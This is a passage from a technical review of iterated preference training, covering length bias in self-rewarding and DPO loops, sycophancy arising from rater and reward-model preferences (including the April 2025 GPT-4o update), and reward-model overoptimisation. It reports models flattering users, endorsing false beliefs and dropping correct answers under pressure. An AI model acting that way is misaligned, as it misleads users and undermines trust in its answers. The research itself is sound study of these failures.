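| After supervised fine-tuning | 1,092 | 9.9% | 78.7% |
| After one preference round | 1,552 | 15.4% | 80.4% |
| After two preference rounds | 2,552 | 20.4% | 81.7% |

Answer length grew by 42% in the first round and 64% in the second. It grew even though the grading instructions, which gave points for covering the question, also required an answer without extraneous information for full marks. Over the same rounds, the model's ratings came to agree slightly more with human rankings. This does not rule out a length bias, since people may favour longer answers too.

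There is some evidence of real improvement, since later versions did better against a fine-tuned baseline when three of the researchers compared answers to 50 instructions without knowing which model had written them. Scores on tests with fixed answers stayed flat or fell slightly, and accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues note that length may have contributed to the higher win rates. Their experiment had only two preference rounds and no run without self-grading, so it shows drift but not where the drift would have ended.

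In the DPO experiment that accompanies their theory of iterated learning, Ren and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data. At every update, the model wrote several answers, a separate language model ranked them by helpfulness, and DPO trained the model on the best and worst. The average length of its answers rose along with its win rate against the starting model, and its answers ended up much longer than those of a model trained by ordinary RLHF. That comparison does not isolate the effect of repetition, because the two models also differed in training method.

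Ren and colleagues then told the judge that it was laconic and preferred concise answers. Length rose more slowly and the answers stayed about as helpful. A stronger version of the instruction kept answers short but made them much less helpful. In their theory, the instruction narrows the set of behaviours that pass selection, and narrowing it too far leaves no helpful ones.

*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) uses more neutral instructions, which tell the judge only that length should not influence its verdict. This helps only if the judge can follow the instruction, whereas a preference for brevity can offset a bias that the judge cannot suppress.

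### Penalties for length

Park and colleagues build the correction into training. They subtract $\alpha$ from the reward for every token and derive the DPO loss that follows:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,] + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

When the preferred answer $y_w$ is longer than the rejected answer $y_l$, the second term already accounts for part of the preference, so the policy has less to learn from the pair. It has more to learn when $y_w$ is shorter.

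A length penalty targets length better than a stronger pull towards the reference model, which is set by $\beta$. Some of Park and colleagues' models with a length penalty and a small $\beta$ wrote answers as short as those of models with a large $\beta$ and no penalty. The penalized models moved further from the reference model and won more often, by nearly 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. Across all the runs, length correlated only weakly with distance from the reference model, so a developer who monitors that distance could easily miss a change in length.

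*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of penalty over three rounds. It started from a 7-billion-parameter chat model and used the same reward model to rate answers throughout. The policy from each round became the starting point and reference model for the next. This setup is close to the case in which a constant bias adds up. Without a penalty, answers grew to about 5,600 characters, compared with about 2,000 for GPT-4, and the long answers contained meaningless repetition and needlessly complicated reasoning.

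With a length penalty in the second and third rounds, answers averaged 2,058 characters after the first round, 1,938 after the second and 2,045 after the third. Reward still rose between the second and third rounds, so it could increase without answers getting longer overall. Training repeatedly on the first round's data brought no significant improvement, which suggests that the later gains depended on new answers, the updated reference model, or both.

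A length penalty adds up over rounds in the same way as a length bias. In the bell-curve example, a penalty of $\alpha$ per token changes the growth in each round to

$$\frac{(b-\alpha)\,s^2}{\beta}$$

With a moving reference model, the average length therefore stays constant only if $\alpha$ equals $b$. A weaker penalty slows the growth, and a stronger one makes answers shorter in every round. Liu and colleagues kept lengths stable for two rounds with a constant penalty, but over more rounds the effect of a small error in $\alpha$ would accumulate.

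Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, estimate the penalty anew in each round. Their method, DICE, starts from a model that has already been through DPO and uses the reward implicit in that training to rate new answers:

$$r_t(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y \mid x)} - \alpha\,|y|$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of characters in the answer. The fraction compares the latest policy with the one before it, so an answer scores highly if the last round made it more likely. With exact training and no length penalty, the score would equal the previous round's reward up to a constant, and each new round would apply the preferences in the original ratings again.

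The implicit reward favoured length more than the ratings did. Preferred and rejected answers in the original data were about equally long, but among 16 new answers to each prompt, the one with the highest implicit reward was on average 1,031 characters longer than the one with the lowest. Part of this gap comes from comparing extremes. If rewards and lengths follow bell curves, the best and worst of 16 answers differ in length about three times as much as the better and worse of two. But the gap would still be near zero if the reward did not depend on length, so training must have introduced a bias that the average lengths in the data did not show. Chen and colleagues chose the value of $\alpha$ that brought the average gap closest to zero, which left the highest-reward answers 21 characters shorter on average than the lowest-reward ones.

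### How much of the extra text is useful

If the judge scores longer answers higher, a model can raise its raw win rate by writing longer answers without improving them, so the length-controlled win rate is a better guide. The table shows Liu and colleagues' results on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Average length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1,376 | 12.4% | 17.7% |
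| Three rounds, no penalty | about 5,600 | 57.6% | 45.5% |
| Three rounds, with penalty | 2,045 | 50.3% | 50.5% |

Without the length penalty, the raw win rate rose by 45 points and the length-controlled rate by 28, so the repeated rounds made the answers better as well as longer. The model with the penalty improved by 33 points while writing far less, so most of the extra text was probably padding. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user queries, the model scored 18.1% after three rounds without the penalty and 20.7% after three rounds with it, both below the 22.1% from a single round of DPO.

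These figures may overstate the quality of all the trained models. GPT-4 both judged the AlpacaEval answers and produced the rankings used to train the reward model, so any other preference of GPT-4's would count as quality. Accuracy on school mathematics problems, which can be measured without a judge, fell from 72.0% to 65.8% over the three rounds with the penalty. Liu and colleagues do not report accuracy without the penalty, so it is unclear whether the penalty caused the drop.

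Chen and colleagues tested the length correction in a single round, starting from Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model with a raw win rate of 10.7% and a length-controlled win rate of 12.7%. They also tried replacing half of the new pairs with pairs from the original preference data.

| Original data | Length correction | Average length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
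| None | None | 2,570 | 15.4% | 13.3% |
| None | Estimated | 2,109 | 19.3% | 18.9% |
| None | Double the estimate | 876 | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Half | None | 2,600 | 19.1% | 15.9% |
| Half | Estimated | 1,848 | 17.7% | 19.0% |
| Half | Double the estimate | 1,185 | 10.8% | 14.9% |

Without the correction or the original data, the raw win rate rose by almost five points but the length-controlled rate rose by less than one, so nearly all the apparent progress came from longer answers. Mixing in the original data improved the length-controlled rate but shortened answers only when the correction was also on. Original data can therefore preserve quality without stopping a particular bias, especially if the data don't reward brevity.

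A second round of DICE brought further gains, raising Zephyr's length-controlled rate to 20.7%. For a model based on Llama 3, the raw rate rose from 25.8% to 31.0%, but the length-controlled rate rose only from 25.1% to 27.6%. The widening gap suggests that some length bias returned despite the correction. When Chen and colleagues had Zephyr judge its own answers through a prompt, much as in Yuan and colleagues' method, the raw rate stayed at about 18% in the second round and the length-controlled rate fell from 15.4% to 14.1%. They saw no further improvement from DICE after three rounds.

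### Familiar style and consistent judgments

Controlling for length does not remove the judge's other preferences, including one for text like its own. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models for a related bias, toward or against the styles of particular language models. They used ten language models to measure how likely each of 4,800 answers was, and compared each model's figure with the median of the other nine. An answer that is unusually likely under one model compared with the others is written in something like that model's style. The correlation between this measure and reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but for some pairs of reward model and style it was between 0.2 and 0.4, positive or negative. Correlations of that size would mean that style accounts for 4–16% of the variation in how a reward model ranks answers.

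A judge's preference for its own style matters most when it compares its answers with another model's. In self-rewarding training, the same model writes both answers in a pair, so a general preference for its own writing gives neither an advantage. The judge could still favour whichever answer is more typical of its writing. The loop would then more closely resemble the one Fu and colleagues analyse, in which the reward is the model's own log-probability and the initial preferences sharpen from round to round.

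In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) try to limit the errors that self-rewarding models pass on. They observed that in models of around 7 billion parameters, the gains from self-rewarding could fade after several rounds, and suspected that bias was building up in the rewards. They argue that this happens partly because self-rewarding forces the model to pick a winner even when two answers are equally good, and DPO then treats that arbitrary choice as certain.

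CREAM ranks each set of answers twice, once with the current model's implicit reward and once with the previous round's. The agreement between the rankings gives a consistency rate $C$, which sets how far training trusts the current model's choice:

$$C\,\mathcal{L}(y \succ y') + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}(y' \succ y)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(y \succ y')$ is the DPO loss when $y$ is the preferred answer, and the second term is the loss with the order reversed. For a single pair, the sum is smallest when the difference between the two implicit rewards equals $\log\frac{C}{1-C}$. With $C = 0.5$ the target is zero, so the model learns no preference. With $C = 0.9$ the target is 2.2, whereas ordinary DPO, in which $C = 1$, pushes the difference up without limit. Wang and colleagues report that CREAM made rewards more consistent and improved performance on a range of benchmarks.

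Checking judgments for consistency detects random errors better than it detects a stable bias. If pairs of answers are equally good, two judges who choose at random agree on half of them, while two judges who each independently pick the longer answer 90% of the time agree on 82%. CREAM would therefore treat the length-biased judgments as more reliable than the random ones. Answer length would still grow more slowly than under ordinary DPO, which treats both kinds of judgment as certain, but a constant bias can build up even when its effect in each round is weak.

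### Length bias in newer reward models

The experiments with repeated rounds date from 2024, and several of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalise padding. If the reference model is updated each round, such a penalty could make answers shorter every time.

Whether a reward model appears to favour length also depends on how researchers measure it. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models that penalised padding on mathematics problems, tended to give higher rewards to longer answers on RewardBench 2, a broad benchmark for reward models. The correlation between length and reward was 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the oldest model in the study. These correlations pool answers to different prompts, some of which need longer answers than others. Preference training compares answers to the same prompt, so the correlation within each prompt is more relevant.

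Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published correction that estimates the overall relationship between length and reward and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval prompts, it cut the pooled correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04, averaged across five reward models. But within prompts, all four of the newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. On mathematics problems, all five models favoured longer answers after the correction.

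Fein and colleagues remove a direction for length from the reward model's internal activations before it computes a reward. They find this direction by taking the difference between the average activations for padded answers and for concise ones. On AlpacaEval prompts, the correction reduced the average within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04. When the corrected reward models picked the best of 64 answers, the length-controlled win rate improved for four of the five models.

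Neither group repeated the training round, but their results are relevant to developers who do. A correction estimated on one set of answers can fail on another, and every round produces a new set. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on answers from a policy that has been optimised against it, and tracking confidence and sycophancy as well as length. None of the 30 published works on such corrections that they surveyed reported enough to show that the correction had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. In their own experiment with a length penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on open factual questions also fell, from 56% to 41%. If a developer penalised the resulting overconfidence in the next round, that penalty could move the bias again.

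Length and sycophancy may be linked in a similar way. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after allowing for differences between models and prompts. Disagreement plausibly takes more explaining, so a rater who prefers short answers would also tend to reward agreement. But the length penalty in their training experiment did not significantly change how often the model gave in to users, so the link may be too weak to matter in a single round.

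## Sycophancy learned from human raters

Sycophancy is harder to track from round to round than answer length, which a program can measure, because judging it requires knowing what the user believes and whether that belief is true. Most research covers the separate steps by which raters' liking for agreement could reach a model: the ratings, the reward model and a single policy update.

### Raters who sometimes prefer agreement

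*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user's tentative wrong guess reduced Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%.

The developers of all five assistants had used human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause of sycophancy in human ratings. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. A logistic regression on those features predicted 71.3% of people's choices in held-out data, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model did. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of a preference.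 People also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed the probability of a preference by more than about six percentage points.

A small preference for agreement can have a large effect after training. If a rater picks the agreeing answer 56% of the time, six points above an even split, the implied reward difference is 0.24. With a penalty weight of 0.1, one exact round would then raise agreement from 20% to 74%. When the user is wrong, however, a correction gains reward for being truthful, so the outcome depends on whether the preference for truth or for agreement is stronger.

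Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the preference model used to train Claude 2, both by reinforcement learning and by picking the highest-scoring of several answers. Some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They then made the preference model less sycophantic by adding a dialogue to its prompt in which the user asks for the truth. Answers picked with the original version were less truthful than those picked with the modified one. Both people and preference models usually, but not always, preferred a correction to a well-written sycophantic answer.

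### When one update increases sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues work out exactly when training on a given reward makes a model more sycophantic. Let $A$ be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. For any prompt, the change in the average of $A$ between the reference model and the optimal policy is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left(A,\, e^{r/\beta}\right)}{Z}$$

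Under the optimal policy, the average of $A$ equals the reference model's average of $A\,e^{r/\beta}$ divided by $Z$, where $Z$ is the reference model's average of $e^{r/\beta}$. Subtracting the reference model's average of $A$ leaves the covariance of $A$ and $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference model, divided by $Z$. Sycophancy therefore rises if agreeing answers are over-represented among the high-reward answers that the reference model already writes, with the highest rewards weighted most heavily.

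Because $A$ takes only two values, the formula simplifies. Let $p$ be the reference model's probability of agreeing, $m_1$ the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing answers, and $m_0$ the same average over its corrections. The change is then

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

This is the same as multiplying the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$. If the ratio is 1.65, a model that agrees half the time moves to 62%, while one that agrees 1% of the time moves only to 1.6%. A single update therefore hardly changes a model that is certain of the facts whatever the user thinks. But if the ratio stayed at 1.65 and the reference model were updated after each round, agreement would rise from 1% to 60% in ten rounds.

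When optimisation is weak, meaning that $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. The change is then approximately

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)}{\beta}\,\left(\bar{r}_1 - \bar{r}_0\right)$$

where $\bar{r}_1$ and $\bar{r}_0$ are the average rewards of agreeing answers and corrections. This is the mean-gap condition: a weakly optimised model becomes more sycophantic if agreement earns a higher reward on average.

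Under stronger optimisation, a few answers with very high rewards can matter more than the average rewards. Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample in which every agreeing answer scores 1, while most corrections score 0 and a few score much higher. If 5% of the corrections score 3, agreement has the higher average reward, 1 against 0.15. If the reference model agrees 20% of the time, agreement rises to 26% with $\beta = 1$ but falls to 8% with $\beta = 0.5$, because stronger optimisation gives much more weight to the corrections that score 3. Two rounds at $\beta = 1$ with a moving reference model have the same optimum as one round at $\beta = 0.5$, so agreement would rise in the first round and fall in the second even though the reward stayed the same. If a few agreeing answers had the very high scores instead, sycophancy could fall at first and rise later.

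A similar result holds for best-of-$N$ sampling, in which the reference model writes $N$ answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward. Let $U$ be the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. That answer beats $N-1$ independent rivals with probability $U^{N-1}$, and the change in agreement is

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left(A,\, U^{N-1}\right)$$

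In an extreme case, every one of the 20% of answers that agree with the user outscores all the others. Best-of-4 then returns an agreeing answer 59% of the time, and best-of-16 does so 97% of the time. Unlike the results for training, this formula does not assume that an optimiser has reached its optimum.

### From ratings to a reward gap

The next question is which ratings produce a higher average reward for agreement. Shapira and colleagues show that the relevant comparisons are mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. They define the raters' bias on a prompt as the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer:

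$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{P(y_0 \succ y_1 \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $y_1$ is an agreeing answer and $y_0$ is a correction, both drawn from the reference model. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters exactly and the reward model is trained on unlimited ratings, $B(x)$ equals the difference in average reward between agreeing answers and corrections. Under the formula, the difference in reward between two answers equals the log-odds that raters prefer the first to the second, so the averages are equal too.

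The bias is towards whatever the user believes. It can favor the views of users on both sides of a dispute, so a developer can't remove it by collecting equal numbers of prompts from each side.

Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons without creating the gap. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each have a 60% chance of being preferred to a correction, while the rest are absurd and have only a 2% chance. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are slightly negative because the few heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins. Counting how often raters choose agreement could therefore give the wrong sign for this average.

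Real preferences may also fail to fit the Bradley–Terry formula. If all the probabilities for mixed pairs lie between $c$ and $1-c$, and the fitted model misses them by $\varepsilon$ on average, then

$$\bar{r}_1 - \bar{r}_0 \;\ge\; B(x) - \frac{\varepsilon}{c\,(1-c)}$$

With $c = 0.1$ and an average error of two percentage points, the bias must exceed 0.22 to guarantee a gap in favour of agreement. A rater with a bias of 0.22 picks the agreeing answer 55.5% of the time, which is close to the largest effect of any single feature in Sharma and colleagues' data. For biases of that size, a small error is enough to leave the direction of the gap uncertain.

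If raters favour agreement partly because they share the user's mistake, the bias should be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic models than independent rating does, but they did not test this.

### Tests with public reward models

To see how common reward gaps are, Shapira and colleagues used questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set, which draws on collections such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. The user suggested an answer in some prompts and challenged the model's answer with "Are you sure?" in others. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. They scored the answers with three public reward models ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

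Agreement received a higher average reward than correction on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar across the three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, but the overall effect of training would also depend on how much the rewards differed.

The researchers then split the prompts by whether agreement had the higher reward and applied best-of-$N$ sampling to a supervised fine-tuned Llama 3 model. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had the higher reward and fell on the others. A published version of the same Llama model, trained further with PPO, was more sycophantic than the original.

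The best-of-$N$ result confirms that the averages predict the direction of the change in practice, even when a different model writes the answers. It is less informative about why the reward models favoured agreement. The two sets of instructions probably changed the tone and length of the answers as well as the position they took, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for tone or length. At least one prompt, a question about the model's favourite colour, also contained no false belief to endorse.

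### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that would stop an update from increasing sycophancy. They choose the policy closest in KL divergence to the ordinary optimum $\pi^{*}$ among those that agree with false beliefs no more often than the reference model does.

The solution multiplies the probability of every agreeing answer by the same factor, $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$, and rescales. Training produces exactly this policy if the developer replaces the reward $r$ with $r - \lambda A$. Since ordinary training multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$ and the penalty multiplies them by $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$, the two effects cancel when

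$$\lambda = \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

If $m_1$ is no larger than $m_0$, no penalty is needed. If every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction, the penalty is one point. In the example with a few excellent corrections, subtracting the 0.85 gap between the averages would overcorrect, because the right penalty is only 0.33 at $\beta = 1$ and zero at $\beta = 0.5$.

The penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing but does not remove any already in the reference model. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement and false beliefs, and training may reward responses that the detector misclassifies. Setting a separate $\lambda$ for each prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues propose a single value that holds average sycophancy constant, although sycophancy could still rise on some prompts.

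They did not try the penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tested a similar one in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. Their method detected sycophancy with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations, and subtracted the probe's output from the reward. This reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ sampling.

Papadatos and Freedman also found a case in which preference training was not the main source of sycophancy. They examined Starling-LM, an open model made by training OpenChat-3.5 with reinforcement learning. Starling-LM's feedback on a poem was more positive than its neutral feedback 70% of the time if the user liked the poem, and 7% of the time if the user disliked it. Reinforcement learning had increased this sycophancy only slightly. Using Starling's reward model to pick the best of $N$ OpenChat answers clearly reduced sycophancy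 as $N$ grew. The comparison used only 100 poems. The two methods also need not agree, because best-of-$N$ depends only on the ranking of rewards, while training also depends on their size.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a deployed model is an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and found that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

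OpenAI trains these models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals. The April update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

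The mean-gap condition shows how such a change could reverse the direction of training. Suppose the primary reward favours corrections by 0.5 on average and user feedback favours agreement by 1. If the developer adds the feedback with weight $w$, the total gap in favour of agreement is $w - 0.5$. Under weak optimisation, sycophancy therefore falls when $w$ is below 0.5 and rises when it is above 0.5.

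ChatGPT users also rate answers to their own prompts, the arrangement that Shapira and colleagues expect to produce the most sycophancy. But OpenAI's accounts do not test that conjecture, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, and OpenAI published no comparison of models trained with and without the user ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

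The accounts give stronger evidence about using ratings to check a model. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, and the results of its other automated tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it partly because users in a small trial had liked it. If users favour agreement, a trial based on their approval will tend to favour a sycophantic model, just as training on their approval does. OpenAI has since said it would add sycophancy tests and treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release.

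The case provides little evidence about repeated rounds. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the preceding year, each with new post-training, but it did not report how sycophantic each version was, what each version kept from the previous one, or which reference model it used.

### Raters under strain

Raters' preferences may also depend on their working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that long periods of stressful or distressing work could change which answers raters prefer. They extend the Bradley–Terry formula by letting the reward depend on the rater's state $s$, which includes mood and attention:

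$$P_s(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1 \mid s) - r(x,y_2 \mid s)\big)$$

The reward model then learns from the average of these probabilities across the states raters were in. Suppose a rested rater is indifferent between a comforting answer and a plainer one, while a strained rater prefers the comforting answer 73% of the time. If half the ratings come from strained raters, the comforting answer is preferred in about 62% of comparisons. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would only measure that figure more precisely.

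Checking whether raters agree would not reveal the problem, because people under the same strain may favor the same answers. The preference also need not involve a user's belief. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect it to affect how quickly and strongly an answer validates the user's feelings, and how much of the answer does so before turning to advice. This fits the broader use of "sycophancy" better than it fits Shapira and colleagues' definition.

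This is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not measured an effect, but their audit plan includes five predictions and a pilot study on public models. Most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content rather than people who rank answers. A direct test would have the same raters judge the same pairs of answers under different conditions.

### Sycophancy at each stage of training

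If raters' preferences were the main source of sycophancy, it should rise sharply at the preference-training stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three open models whose developers publish checkpoints from each training stage. Their three tests measured how often a model dropped a correct answer under pressure, sided with a user's opinion, and gave advice that protected the user's self-image.

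| Test | Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
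| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The largest increase after supervised fine-tuning came from training OLMo 3 on tasks with automatically checked answers, which raised its sycophancy on opinions by 11.7 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training plays a secondary role.

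Human preferences may still have had an indirect influence. Larger models that had been through preference training wrote much of the data for supervised fine-tuning. A smaller model could learn sycophancy by imitating them, and it would then appear in the table as an effect of the fine-tuning stage.

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in the same OLMo model. They asked 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways. OLMo 3 7B abandoned 12% of its correct answers after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO.

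A preference for agreement among raters does not explain this rise. Blank and colleagues used a language model to apply Shapira and colleagues' measure of agreement to the DPO data. They found agreement in 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred answer only 10.6% of the time.

The cause seems to be which models wrote the answers. In half the data, a large Qwen model had written every preferred answer and a small one every rejected answer. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to a challenge. DPO rewards whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones, and the trained model apparently learned to resemble the large Qwen model in ways that the data never showed directly. DPO on this half alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, compared with 0.6%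 when the preferred and rejected labels were swapped. Across 15 pairs of models used to write the answers, the log ratio of their sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

A language model picked Tülu 3's preferred answers from those of many models, and sycophancy fell slightly during DPO. When Blank and colleagues replaced the answers with ones from the large and small Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled.

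The theory of rater bias treats each prompt separately and assumes unlimited ratings for it, so it does not account for how a reward model can favour agreement on one kind of prompt because of what it learned from quite different ones. In repeated rounds, the same policy usually writes both answers in a comparison, which should weaken this effect. The effect could return if a developer paired new answers with those of an older model, as Roe and colleagues did in their DPO runs.

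The result also weakens one of Yang and colleagues' arguments. They note that supervised fine-tuning uses between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training, and that the average level of sycophancy, measured from the models' internal activations, is similar in both. But preference training responds to the difference between two answers, so that difference may matter more than the average level.

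*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) offers another reason why studies disagree. A model changes its answer when a user's claim shifts its probabilities by more than the original answer's lead. In 13 checkpoints from five model families, later training multiplied that lead by about two to twenty. A model may therefore change its answer less often after this training, even if the user's claim shifts its probabilities just as much.

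Yao and colleagues also distinguish between shifting towards a claim in the prompt and abandoning an answer when a user objects. Base models already did the first, and shifted more if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But they mostly kept their answers when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every later checkpoint abandoned its answers more often than the base models did. Tülu 3 did so most often after supervised fine-tuning and less often after DPO, while OLMo 2 did so more often after each stage.

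The largest of these studies, Huang and Cai's *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), covers 741 checkpoints from 10 model families, along 30 paths from early training to a final model. They gave each model a moral question and a verdict presented as its own, then had a user disagree. Most models already yielded to the user before post-training began. From the base model to the final one, the effect of a user's opposing opinion on the chance that the model changed its verdict typically moved by 11 percentage points, up in some cases and down in others. Yao and colleagues found more resistance in base models, perhaps because the questions were factual and the models had chosen their own answers.

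None of these studies varies the number of preference rounds while keeping everything else the same. The stages differ in data and training method as well as order, so a rise in sycophancy from one stage to the next can't be attributed to repetition. Shapira and colleagues' theorems cover one update from one reference model. Extending them to many rounds requires assuming that agreeing with the user continues to earn more reward as the policy's answers change.

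An experiment could test this by training the same model for different numbers of rounds with the same raters, prompts and total number of ratings, once with a fixed reference model and once with a moving one. It would need to record results for individual questions as well as the average. Huang and Cai found that two models trained from the same base could have similar average sycophancy but be swayed on different questions. A final model's own checkpoint after DPO predicted which questions would sway it far better than a model trained from the same base by another route did. An average that stayed flat over several rounds could therefore hide growing sycophancy on some questions and growing resistance on others.

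## Retraining the reward model on fresh labels

Repeated rounds can also correct mistakes, and the best evidence of this comes from research on overoptimisation, where training keeps raising the reward model's score while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. A policy trained against a reward model for long enough starts to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly. If raters then judge those answers, a new reward model trained on their judgements can learn to score them lower.

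### Measuring overoptimisation

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human ratings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of people, both to label data for a smaller reward model and to judge the trained policy. Ackermann and colleagues later used the same method for summaries.

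As training went on, the gold score rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, so a smaller $b$ lets the policy move further before quality drops. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, while $a$ hardly changed.

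Random error alone would not produce this fall. Suppose the learned reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, both following bell curves with the same spread. Each extra point of learned reward then brings half a point of gold reward on average, so gold reward rises more slowly but doesn't fall. The fall must have another cause, such as errors that get larger on the unusual answers a trained policy writes.

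Gao and colleagues also found that the KL penalty acted like stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. DPO has no separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that it overoptimizes too. The same formula fits DPO and its relatives when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimization.

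One remedy works within a single round. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same ratings and gave each answer the lowest of the five scores. They flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the ensemble prevented overoptimisation with no noticeable loss of quality, whereas a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced quality considerably.

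### Four rounds with a simulated rater

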